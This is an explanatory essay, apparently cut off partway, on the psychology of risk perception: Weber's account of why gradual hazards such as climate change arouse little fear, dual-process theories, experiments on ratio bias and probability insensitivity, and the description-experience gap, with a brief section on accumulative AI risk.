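# Experiential and analytic risk processing, and why gradual hazards fail to frighten

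## The puzzle of known dangers that do not frighten

People judge danger in two ways. In experiential processing, a person quickly senses that something is unsafe through association, memory and feeling. Analytic processing is deliberate reasoning with rules, probabilities and evidence. Psychologists have used this distinction to explain why some dangers cause little fear even in people who know the figures. The explanation matters most for gradual hazards, whose harm builds up in small steps with no single event marking the start. Climate change is the standard example and the subject of much of the research.

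Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, began her paper *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) by observing that some climate scientists were alarmed enough to leave their usual venues and testify before Congress or write for the popular press. She noted that citizens and officials, with a few exceptions, were much less concerned.

In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, Weber (2010) described climate scientists as having more information than the public, and more reliable information. Some of them had also watched the effects of warming in the Arctic or on Pacific islands. Their training inclined them to trust models and statistics. All three differences would tend to make scientists more concerned, so the contrast between the groups cannot by itself show which of them matters. The size of the gap in concern was also uncertain.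 Weber cited a Pew poll in which 84% of scientists and 49% of the public said that human activity was warming the earth, but that poll measured belief about a cause. She acknowledged in a footnote that nobody had yet directly compared how concerned climate scientists and the public were.

Experts also do not always worry more than everyone else. Technical experts see less risk in nuclear power than other people do. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a study of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 nonexperts, found that the experts gave lower probabilities. The puzzle is therefore the fairly narrow one of how a person can accept a grim figure and still feel little fear.

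### Weber's three claims

Weber's first claim is that feeling drives protective action. She called affect, the good or bad feeling that a thing or prospect evokes, "the wellspring of action". Fear or worry pushes people to leave a dangerous place, or to change it until they feel safer. When feeling and calculation disagree, she argued, people usually act on the feeling. A person with a phobia, for example, knows that the avoidance is useless but continues it. With climate change, calculation indicates serious danger, but people do not feel afraid.

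Weber pointed out that reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use the scientific labels, which should not happen if people attended only to outcomes and their probabilities. She also cited survey data that linked national differences in worry about global warming to willingness to pay more for petrol. This is a correlation, and worried countries may differ from calm ones in many other respects. Weber thought worry might be necessary for sensible protective behaviour, but not sufficient.

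Her second claim is that personal exposure to bad consequences, usually repeated, produces worry more effectively than reading a statistical summary and trying to imagine the consequences. In 2006 few Americans, even among farmers and fishermen, whose income depends on the weather, had suffered a harm that they could attribute to global warming. Experience can also reassure, since people who live with a hazard and come to no harm tend to rate it lower. Even when people are harmed, they have to connect the harm with its cause. In 2010 Weber mentioned research in which people who had been through floods were no more concerned about climate change than others, and suggested that they might not have seen the link.

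The third claim is that feelings of risk correspond poorly to objective measures, such as the likelihood or size of harm. Weber drew on work by Paul Slovic and other psychologists, who asked people to rate many hazards on a range of characteristics. Slovic's 1987 map placed 81 hazards on two dimensions. "Dread risk" is high for catastrophes over which people feel they have no control, such as a nuclear reactor accident, and "unknown risk" is high for dangers that are new or hard to detect. Climate change scores low on both if people picture it as a slow drift in average temperature, because it then seems familiar and manageable. It comes near the dreaded hazards only when they picture it as abrupt. Weber attributed the pattern to evolution, arguing that quick alarms suited the dangers of early human life, but this explanation is more conjecture than finding.

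*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* complicates this third claim. Worry largely explained how much people there wanted action, as Weber would expect, but it depended heavily on how probable they thought the harm was. The two results are compatible, because a person's estimate may be far from the true probability. But feelings do seem to respond to people's own estimates of probability.

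### Gradual, rare, delayed, statistical

Writers on climate change often run together four properties of a hazard. Each of them can keep fear low, for a different reason.

Some hazards are hard to detect because they are gradual. A worker beside a loud machine can lose his hearing over twenty years without going deaf on any particular day. Weber described climate change as a trend within random fluctuations that would occur even in a stable climate, so a single hot summer cannot show whether the climate is changing. Gradual change also seems to leave time for escape, as in Weber's example of a Floridian who assumes he can always move to Vancouver.

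Low fear of a rare hazard comes from long experience in which it did not happen. According to figures Weber quoted, about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A doctor who has given thousands of these injections remembers almost only uneventful ones and feels little alarm, but some parents read the figure in a brochure and refuse the vaccine. Doctors also have public health to think of, as Weber noted, so how each side learned of the risk explains only part of their disagreement. In this case the statistic frightens people more than experience does, so it is not a general rule that statistics fail to frighten people.

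Delay can keep fear low even when the exposure is sudden and painful. A bad sunburn at fifteen may contribute to a skin cancer at fifty-five, but the forty years in between make it less frightening. Economists usually treat delay by discounting, which shrinks a future cost or benefit by a constant proportion for each year of delay. A harm of size A that is D years away has a present weight of A/(1 + r)^D, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 10%, each further year removes about 9% of the remaining weight. People's choices fit a hyperbolic curve better, for instance A/(1 + kD), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1, a harm of 100 units weighs 50 if it is a year away, 16.7 at five years and 14.3 at six, so the first year of delay removes half of the weight while the sixth removes only a seventh of what remained. Action on climate change does badly under such a rule because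 its costs come now and its benefits come decades later.

Weber thought that the hyperbolic curve mostly describes the behaviour without explaining it. She preferred the explanation of the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. A hurricane due tomorrow brings to mind broken windows and a packed car, while coastal flooding in 2050 brings to mind few such details. Another possibility is that people list their reasons for having something now before their reasons for waiting, and that the first list makes it harder to think of the second. Weber and her colleagues greatly reduced discounting by prompting people to give the reasons for waiting first. She left open whether the same prompt would change how much at risk people feel.

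Finally, people may know a hazard only through statistics. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and raises the rate of lung cancer. It has no colour or smell, so a householder learns of it from a meter and a table of risks. Exposure may be constant and already under way, so the lack of fear need not be due to rarity or a slow build-up. The risk is hard to grasp because reasoning from rates takes training and effort. The householder also has to notice the information and trust whoever supplies it. Weber treated attention and trust as the two main difficulties in learning about climate change from others.

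Climate change is gradual, its extreme events are still uncommon in any one place, its worst harms lie ahead, and most people learn of it from reports. Because it has all four properties, we cannot tell from public calm about the climate which of them is responsible. The properties also call for different remedies. A film about a flooded city makes a distant event concrete but does not help anyone detect a trend. A hundred-year temperature record shows the trend, but because it is a set of numbers, it does not make the harm concrete.

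### Perceived risk, worry, attention and action

The word "concern" is equally loose. It can mean perceived risk (a judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is), worry (an emotion), attention (the time and thought people give to a subject), or action. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between ratings of perceived risk and ratings of worry, even for the same hazard. This fits Weber's account of people who judge a danger to be serious but do not feel it. It also means that a survey of perceived risk is poor evidence about fear.

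Recent American polls show how much the four can differ, with worry now more common than talk or action. In March 2026, 44% of adults told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change, among the highest shares since 1989 and well above the 25% of 2011. To that extent, Weber was right to include the word "yet" in the subtitle of her 2006 paper, "Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)". *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adults conducted a month later by Yale and George Mason universities, found that 66% were at least somewhat worried, including 29% who were very worried. Fewer, 45%, expected global warming to do them personally a moderate amount of harm or more, and 31% discussed the subject with family or friends even occasionally. The share who heard about it in the media at least once a month had fallen from a peak of 57%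 to 39%. In the previous year, 29% had bought from a company at least once to reward it for climate measures.

Attention and worry can also change separately over time. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reports that attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, but worry about it did not.

The step from worry to action matters most for Weber's first claim, and experiments give it modest support. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) pooled experiments that had made people feel or judge a risk to be greater. On average, intentions changed by 0.31 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.23, both small effects. The effects were much larger (0.98 and 0.45) when the experimenters also persuaded people that a protective action would work and that they could carry it out. Because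 the review left out experiments that failed to raise the sense of risk, it gives little evidence of how hard it is to make people feel more at risk.

The results for climate change are less encouraging. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Inducing negative emotion increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1%. The most effective intervention for beliefs raised them by 2.3%, and the most effective for policy support raised it by 2.6%. None increased effort on a time-consuming task that led to tree planting, and several reduced it. This result is consistent with Weber's first claim, because negative emotion induced briefly in an experiment is different from lasting fear. But it contradicts a simpler version of the claim, that frightening people is enough to make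 them act. Felt urgency, meaning worry strong enough to claim attention and prompt action, therefore requires more than a high score on any survey question about concern.

### Accumulative harm from AI

Some harms from artificial intelligence are gradual in the same way. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes by which AI might cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system far more intelligent than people. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses, interact and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total.

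Accumulative AI harm here means any harm that builds up through many uses or deployments of AI, each of which may look acceptable. A slow loss of trust in photographs would count. The term is broader than Kasirzadeh's hypothesis because it does not require the build-up to end in a sudden trigger or a collapse.

### The chain from hazard to action

Weber's claims form a causal chain with two other regularities, which she drew partly from studies of farmers. Each link is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true.

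1. Fear depends more on experiential processing than on analytic processing.
2. Experience of harm feeds that fear better than descriptions do.
3. A gradual hazard supplies little experience that people recognise as harm, because each step is small and the sense of what is normal may move along with it.
4. People therefore depend on figures, and even very large figures evoke little affect.
5. Whatever worry does arise has to compete with worry about other things.
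6. Worry that leads to one protective step fades once a person has taken it, and further worthwhile steps do not follow.

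## Feeling and calculation as two ways of judging risk

Weber based the first step in her argument, that fear is mainly experiential, on three theories that psychologists had developed by the early 2000s. All three distinguish feeling from calculation in roughly the same way, but they differ on what produces a feeling of danger and what people do when that feeling conflicts with the figures.

### Three theories

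Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, set out cognitive-experiential self-theory, which he had first proposed in 1973 as a general theory of personality. He thought no animal could survive by relying on Freud's unconscious, with its wishes and symbols. He replaced it with an "experiential system", through which people and other animals learn from what happens to them. This system operates alongside a "rational system", which corresponds to analytic processing, and each affects the other.

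On this account, experiential processing starts with a concrete event, picture or story. The person automatically recalls similar past events and the feelings that accompanied them. If the feelings are unpleasant, the person tends to act or think in ways that avoid more of them. The person may not notice the feelings, and usually takes the resulting judgment to be self-evident. Only repeated or intense experience changes that judgment. In analytic processing, the person applies rules of logic to words, numbers and other symbols. The conclusion needs justification, and the person can drop it as soon as someone offers a better argument.

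Epstein held that both systems contribute to everything people do. Strong emotion and relevant experience shift the balance towards experiential processing, while recognising that a problem calls for formal analysis shifts it towards analytic processing. He believed that experiential processing has more influence in most situations, because it takes less effort and because people cannot correct for an influence they have not noticed. For example, some people know their fear of flying is irrational but still drive long distances rather than fly. He also recalled a 1991 news report of an airliner that had to turn back after a mouse appeared on board. Passengers endangered the aircraft far more than the mouse did by running screaming into the aisles.

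Some of Epstein's other evidence is weaker. He cited a Gallup poll of 1,236 American adults, about half of whom said they believed in extrasensory perception. Many people evidently hold poorly supported beliefs, but they could have reached them through bad reasoning, without a second system.

Paul Slovic's group applied a similar division to hazards. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2004) describes analysis as slow, effortful work with probabilities, formal logic and risk assessment that produces an estimate. Risk as feelings is fast and mostly automatic. For example, someone who has a bad feeling about nuclear power may judge its risk to be high without weighing any figures. Slovic's group called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

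Risky activities tend to have large benefits, since people would not otherwise put up with them, yet people who rate an activity as risky usually rate its benefits as low. Slovic explains this by the affect heuristic, in which people consult the same good or bad feeling for both judgments. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000. When they presented a technology as riskier, people judged it less beneficial, and when they presented it as more beneficial, people judged it less risky. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) repeated the experiment in two well-powered studies and again found a strong negative relation across three technologies, though with an exception. The finding fits the affect heuristic but does not prove it, because a person who hears that a technology is very useful may infer, without consulting any feeling, that engineers have worked hard on its safety.

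Slovic's group paid more attention to how feeling and analysis work together than to how they conflict. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* emphasised that analytic reasoning is ineffective unless affect guides it, and that both modes have biases and limits.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposes the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, in which conflict between feeling and calculation is central. The hypothesis challenges the usual models in economics and decision research, which describe a person who assesses the possible outcomes of a choice and their likelihood, then combines the two. Where those models include emotion, it is emotion that people expect to feel later, such as regret over a lost bet. The hypothesis concerns the fear or dread that people feel at the moment of choosing.

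In their model, probabilities and outcomes affect both a person's deliberate evaluation of a risk and their feelings about it. Feelings also depend on things that barely enter the evaluation, including how vividly the person can picture the harm, how soon it might come, their past experiences, and their mood. Feeling and evaluation influence each other, and together they produce behaviour. The model uses the word "behaviour" rather than "decision" because a driver who slams on the brakes on ice has not really decided anything. Since feeling and evaluation have different inputs, a person can be terrified of a risk they judge to be tiny, or calm about one they judge to be serious. In their view, the feeling often dominates when the two conflict.

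In research on insurance, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for flight insurance that covered death from "all possible causes". The broader policy includes terrorism, so no consistent calculation makes it worth less. But the word "terrorist", unlike the phrase "all possible causes", brings a frightening picture to mind.

Antonio Damasio's group produced the closest laboratory parallel to knowing of a danger without feeling it. They asked healthy people and patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but contained occasional losses so large that anyone who stayed with them lost money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Everyone avoided the $100 decks immediately after a big loss, but the patients went back to them sooner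 and often went bankrupt, even though they understood the game and wanted to win. Skin conductance showed arousal just before a risky draw in the healthy players but not in the patients.

Loewenstein and colleagues cautioned that brain damage could have caused both the missing arousal and the poor choices. They also noted that the game was set up so that fear helped. If the decks with the large losses had been the better bet overall, the patients would have done better than the healthy players.

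### The jelly-bean draws

Epstein's group used bowls of jelly beans to look for conflict between feeling and calculation in healthy people. In an experiment that Epstein and Lee Kirkpatrick published in 1992, participants could win money by drawing a red bean. One bowl held 1 red bean among 10, and the other held 10 among 100, so the odds were equal. Participants could pay a dime to choose their bowl or leave the choice to chance. Most preferred the large bowl, and many of them paid. Several said they felt foolish doing so.

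In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) then made the large bowl the worse bet. The small bowl always held 1 red bean in 10, while the large one held 9 or fewer in 100. Each red bean drawn won $1. *Methodological approach to ratio bias* reports that 61% of participants chose the large bowl when it held nine red beans, and 40% when it held seven. With five, which made the chance of winning half that of the small bowl, 20% to 30% still chose the large bowl.

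Many participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance when there were more red beans. Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006) compare this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

The mistake cost very little. With a $1 prize, a draw from the bowl with nine red beans was worth 9 cents on average, against 10 cents for the small bowl. With five red beans the difference rose to 5 cents, and fewer people made the mistake. In other trials, a red bean lost the participant $1, so the large bowl was safer, but people were tempted to avoid it because it held more red beans. The results were similar but less extreme. These trials are closer to judging a hazard, so the better-known percentages from the winning trials probably overstate how far people misjudge danger this way.

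Other researchers have found the same pattern in related tasks. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated well-known causes of death as riskier when they saw the number of deaths per 10,000 people instead of per 100, regardless of the actual rate. A 2006 study found the bias in choices between medical treatments with a stated probability of death. Neither study repeated the jelly-bean draws exactly, but they show that the effect is not limited to sweets and small prizes.

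Researchers disagree more about the cause. Epstein proposed that experiential processing handles concrete counts better than ratios. But someone who overlooked the total number of beans would make the same choice, with no feeling involved. In fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account of memory and reasoning, the error comes from overlapping classes. The red beans are also part of the whole bowl, and people lose track of the whole while comparing the parts. Participants' reports favour Epstein, because they said they knew the large bowl was worse, and someone who had merely muddled the ratios would not have known this.

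When people only read about the game with equal odds, the vast majority said they would have no preference and would not pay a cent to choose, but they guessed that most other people would prefer the large bowl. Epstein concluded that people want to appear rational, and that an experimenter has to offer real rewards or ask about other people to overcome this. He may well have been right, but if he could attribute every foolish choice to one system and every sensible choice to the other after seeing the results, the experiments could never have counted against his theory.

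### Paying to avoid a shock

The jelly-bean prizes were too small to arouse much emotion. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked whether people treat probability differently when the outcome stirs strong feeling. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one of the pair's experiments from a 1999 version of the work. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid a 1% or 99% chance of either losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful electric shock.

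| Outcome to avoid | Price at 1% | Price at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Between the two columns, the probability rose 99-fold, the price of avoiding the loss rose 18-fold, and the price of avoiding the shock rose about 1.4-fold. At 1%, people would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss, but at 99% they would pay only a little over half as much.

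Standard theories have trouble with this. They calculate the value of a risky prospect as

V = w(p) × v(x),

where v(x) is how good or bad outcome x is and w(p) is the weight that its probability p receives. In expected utility theory, w(p) is just p. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people actually choose, w(p) is a curve that gives small probabilities more weight than they deserve. But it is the same curve for every outcome. When the same harm is compared at two probabilities, v(x) therefore cancels:

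V at 99% ÷ V at 1% = w(0.99) ÷ w(0.01).

If prices are proportional to V, this ratio should be the same for the shock and the loss. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the curve changes with affect. For emotional outcomes, it is steep near impossibility and certainty, and flat in between.

On this view, strong feeling depends more on whether a harm is possible than on how likely it is. Loewenstein and colleagues attributed this to mental images. A person who imagines an electric shock imagines much the same thing whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Going from no chance to a small chance brings the image to mind, and further increases add little. They cited a survey about insect spray in which people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings. *Music, pandas, and muggers*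 (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) later extended the argument from probabilities to quantities, which is relevant to why large numbers of victims have a weak effect on feeling.

This could make a slowly rising danger hard to fear. Suppose the chance that a family will lose its house to flooding rises from 5% to 50% over several decades. The expected loss grows tenfold, but the family's mental picture of the flooded house stays the same. This is an inference from laboratory studies, in which people usually saw fixed, stated odds. Research on the description–experience gap suggests that people who learn the odds from experience may respond differently.

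The prices have another possible explanation. People can easily work out 99% of $20, but few have any idea how much they would pay to avoid a shock. Participants may have named similar sums at both probabilities because they did not know what to say.

Measurements of bodily arousal do not have this problem. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed, participants waited through a countdown for a real shock, knowing its stated probability. Their heart rate and skin conductance depended on how strong they expected the shock to be, but not on its probability unless that was zero. Similarly, in Weber and Hsee's study of risky investments, the prices people offered depended on both the probabilities and the sums at stake, but their ratings of how worried they would be while waiting for the result were far less sensitive to the probabilities. *Category size bias* describes a 1998 study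 in which changing how outcomes were grouped affected people's feelings of risk but not their numerical estimates.

Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's own experiments, however, failed to replicate. In the original, people choosing between two certain prizes preferred cash to a kiss from a favourite film star, but they preferred the kiss when there was only a small chance of getting either. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a joint project by many laboratories, repeated the experiment. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a tiny difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03). The atlas lists no attempt to repeat the shock prices. The failed replication is evidence against the idea that affect changes the weighting curve in general, but it does not affect the arousal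 studies, which are now the better evidence that fear is insensitive to probability.

Those studies seem to contradict *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, in which worry depended heavily on how probable people thought a harm was. But that survey covered many hazards, and people presumably regarded some of them as practically impossible. If they worried only about the hazards they thought could happen to them, worry and probability would be strongly correlated even if worry hardly changed with probability among those hazards. People's feelings may also have influenced their probability estimates. In an experiment by Eric Johnson and Tversky, people who had read a sad newspaper article gave higher estimates for various causes of death than people who had read a happy one.

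### The dispute over two systems

Many psychologists outside the study of risk also divide thinking into two kinds. Critics have attacked all these theories for requiring the features of thinking to come in two bundles. Epstein's comparison of his two systems, for example, lists eleven contrasts, such as fast against slow, images against symbols, and emotional against logical. If each could vary independently, there would be 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations rather than two.

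Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009) that nobody had established the existence of two separate systems, because theorists had no clear criterion for what counts as a separate system and had not shown that the features assigned to each one occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They concentrated on four features that psychologists often assume occur together: whether a mental process is intentional, whether it is conscious, whether it can be controlled, and whether it takes much attention. Ordinary activities can have some of these features without the others. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose but with almost no attention, so the action is deliberate by one standard and automatic by another.

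Epstein himself allowed for mixed cases. He thought experiential processing was mainly nonverbal, but accepted that emotional words could trigger it. He also thought it was closely tied to affect, but that well-practised behaviour gradually becomes free of affect. With enough such exceptions, a judgment's speed is weak evidence that it is emotional or that it came from experience.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already replied to the earlier criticisms in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They stopped treating most of the listed features as defining ones, and preferred to speak of two types of processing instead of two systems. Type 1 processes run automatically once triggered and do not need working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes need it and allow people to reason about imagined situations. Speed, emotion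 and the other features often accompany one type or the other but do not define it, so fast reasoning or a slow emotion does not contradict the theory.

The reply is a reasonable defence of dual-process theory, but it supports an argument about fear less well. If emotion does not define Type 1 processing, a person can become worried by thinking hard, which seems to be how many people come to worry about distant dangers. Loewenstein and colleagues themselves cited researchers who connect anxiety with working memory and planning, including the psychologist David Barlow, who called the capacity for anxiety and the capacity to plan two sides of the same coin.

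The best physiological evidence for fear without deliberation concerns sudden events. Joseph LeDoux and others found a direct nerve pathway from the thalamus, which does crude early processing of signals from the senses, to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. This helps explain why a loud noise frightens people before they know what made it. A slow rise in average temperature produces no sudden sensory signal, so the pathway cannot explain why some people fear it and others do not.

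### When feeling and calculation disagree

Weber's claim that feeling usually prevails over calculation does not follow even if there are two distinct ways of judging risk. The 2001 paper she co-authored was more cautious, stating that feeling and evaluation typically work together and that feeling "often" dominates when they diverge.

Her example of phobia gives the claim little support, because people with phobias are by definition those whose fear is stronger than their judgment. A nervous passenger who boards the plane anyway has the same conflict but does not appear in the clinical literature. "Usually" is a claim about frequency, and nobody has counted how such conflicts end in daily life.

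In the jelly-bean experiments, a majority chose the large bowl only when its odds were worse by a single percentage point. When it held seven red beans in 100, 60% of participants chose the bowl with better odds. These percentages do not measure how often feeling overrides calculation, because not everyone felt a conflict between the two. Some of those who chose the better odds told Epstein that they had to overcome the temptation of the large bowl, while others could not imagine why anyone would choose it.

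In another of Epstein's studies, reasoning changed how participants felt. They imagined having an accident while backing out of a parking space that a friend had asked them to use, and listed their first three thoughts. Many began by blaming the friend and feeling angry. By the third thought, they had accepted that the accident was their own fault, and their anger had turned to guilt. The accident was imaginary and the stakes were low, but the first emotional reaction clearly did not last.

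Studies that relate feelings to choices without setting up a conflict have had mixed results. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with no other transport and five miles to walk. The students expected to be more worried than the average student (3.71 against 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5) and thought themselves more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Those who saw a larger difference in worry also tended to see a larger difference in behaviour (r = 0.58). The correlation is substantial, but students who thought the ride more dangerous would have had more reason both to worry and to leave. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people's feelings about their options and the possible outcomes predicted their risky choices.

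Attempts to change people's choices by changing their emotions have been less successful. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and colleagues brought to mind either a positive or a negative experience. They found no systematic effect on how much risk people took, and their results cast doubt on fear as the mechanism. However, people who felt better did take more risk.

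Fear can also lead to quite different actions, so knowing that people are acting on a feeling may not be enough to predict what they will do. In a 1966 study by Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts, visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. The most frightening film made them less willing to have a chest X-ray but led to a greater reduction in smoking.

Applying Weber's claim to gradual hazards raises a more basic difficulty. A person with a phobia judges the danger calmly but avoids it out of strong fear. Someone who reads about climate change and remains unmoved judges the danger to be worrying but has no particular feeling about it, and only the cost and effort of acting oppose that judgment. Damasio's patients are the nearest parallel, but they had brain damage. Healthy people often protect themselves without being afraid at the time, for example by fastening a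 seat belt for a short drive. Habit and the law help them do so, but a new, gradual hazard may have neither. Worry could therefore be important for starting protection without being necessary every time.

The claim that fear comes from experiential processing is nearly true by definition, because experiential processing includes judging by feeling. The claim can be tested only if it specifies what produces the fear. The evidence supports the more specific claim that vivid images, personal experience and the mere possibility of harm have more effect on people's fear than on their considered estimates, while differences in stated probability have more effect on the estimates. People can therefore accept a high estimate of a danger and feel little fear. Fear makes protective action more likely in some circumstances.

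The later steps in the explanation need only this. They depend on gradual hazards providing few of the experiences and images that produce fear, but not on the brain having two separate systems or on feeling usually prevailing over calculation.

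## Learning about danger from experience and from description

Weber next argues that living through harm makes people more fearful than reading about it does. Her main evidence came from gambling experiments in which people chose between the same options after learning about them in different ways. In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as an investor might in a fund's brochure. In a decision from experience, they encounter the outcomes one at a time and have to estimate how common each one is.

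Making a decision from experience differs from experiential processing, since people can learn from a run of outcomes without much feeling and can be terrified by a description. Whether the experiments are evidence about fear therefore depends on what causes the difference in people's choices.

### Cards, buttons and pie charts

Weber, Shafir and Blais, in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (2004), gave people pairs of card decks. In one pair, every card in the first deck was worth $9, while the second deck held 45 cards worth $10 and 5 worth nothing. People turned over cards from either deck, putting each one back, until they felt ready to choose a deck for a single draw that paid real money. 24% chose the sure $9. In a separate experiment, people saw the contents of the decks as pie charts, and 72% chose the sure $9.

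Weber listed the results for all five pairs in her 2006 paper. In each pair, the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure amount. The middle column below shows each gamble's standard deviation divided by its average payoff.

| Sure amount | Gamble | Risk per dollar of return | Chose sure amount after sampling | Chose sure amount from pie chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 3 | 68% | 40% |
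| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 1 | 58% | 24% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 1 | 39% | 25% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 1 | 42% | 45% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 0.33 | 24% | 72% |

The rare outcome was the $10 prize in the first row and the blank card in the last. People who had sampled the cards chose as if both rare outcomes mattered little. Most of those who saw pie charts gambled on the rare prize and avoided the risk of the rare blank. Psychologists say people underweight an outcome if it affects their choices less than its probability warrants, and overweight it if it affects their choices more than that.

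Underweighting cannot explain the second row, where neither outcome was rare and the difference was still 34 percentage points. Weber and colleagues focused mainly on the ratio in the middle column, the coefficient of variation. In their review of experiments on foraging birds and insects, it predicted the animals' choices far better than variance did. It also fits people's choices after sampling, since fewer took the sure amount as the ratio fell. Choices from pie charts did not follow this pattern. On this evidence, people who learn from experience judge risk more like other animals do, though the evidence concerns their choices and not their fear.

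Later experimenters mostly replaced the cards with two unmarked buttons on a screen. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes three versions. In the sampling version, people press both buttons as often as they like and then make one choice that counts. In the partial-feedback version, every press counts, and people see only what the button they pressed paid. In the full-feedback version, they also see what the other button would have paid. The two feedback versions are closer to daily life, where people usually learn about a danger by exposing themselves to it.

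The pattern also appears when people choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most people who read the odds accept the sure loss, but most who learn them by pressing buttons take the gamble.

The description–experience gap is the difference between the choices people make from description and those they make from experience when the options are the same. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, is the largest review of the gap and draws on data from 28 publications. In sampling experiments, according to Hertwig and Wulff, the gap averaged 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, but only 7 points when both options were risky. Experiments with partial feedback produced similar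 gaps of 22.7 and 7.9 points. The effect is therefore fairly modest on average, and the 48-point difference over the sure $9 is unusually large.

### Long calm and short alarm

Weber explained the gap by the way people update their impressions. They adjust their view of an option after each outcome, so recent outcomes count for more than old ones. A simple version of this rule is

V ← V + α(x − V),

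where V is the person's current impression of the option, x is the latest outcome, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the impression moves towards that outcome.

Take a household with a 5% chance each year of a flood that costs it 100. In other years it loses nothing, so its expected loss is 5 a year. Let α be 0.2 and let the household start with no concern, at V = 0. After a flood,

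V = 0 + 0.2 × (−100 − 0) = −20.

The household is now four times as alarmed as the odds justify. Each quiet year removes a fifth of the remaining alarm, because V + 0.2 × (0 − V) = 0.8V. The impression recovers to −16 after one quiet year, −12.8 after two and −5.2 after six. After seven it is −4.2, so the household is too calm, and after ten it is about −2. Floods come 20 years apart on average.

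At any given time, about 70% of households with a 5% annual chance of flooding have gone seven years without a flood (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Nearly all of these are calmer than they should be, and most of the other 30% are too alarmed. If all the households could swap their 5% annual chance of losing 100 for a sure loss of 5 a year, more than two-thirds would refuse, although the expected loss is the same.

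Under the rule in this example, the average impression across many households settles at exactly −5, because a few very frightened households balance a larger number of complacent ones. Weber's statement that rare events have too little influence on average therefore needs correcting. The rule still makes the typical household too calm, which is enough to explain the experiments, since experimenters count how many people choose each option. The rule also fits Weber's observation that decisions from experience vary more from person to person.

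Alarm fades in this way only if the person remains exposed to the hazard. A household that moves to a hill after the flood has no more quiet years beside the river, so its impression of living beside the river stays at −20. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a stove lid and never sits on one again, even a cold one. People who lived through the Great Depression, for example, took fewer financial risks afterwards. But someone who cannot move away from a hazard, such as climate change, keeps having uneventful days, so their alarm can still fade.

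People probably stay calm for longer than the rule predicts. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) had 36 people choose repeatedly between two "money machines" that added or deducted 10 points. One machine always had a 50% chance of winning. The other had a 70% chance for the first 40 rounds, then an unannounced drop to 30% for the remaining 60. In rounds 21 to 40, people chose the better machine an average of 13.8 times out of 20. In the last 20 rounds, when the 50% machine was better, they chose it only 10.4 times, barely more often than by chance.

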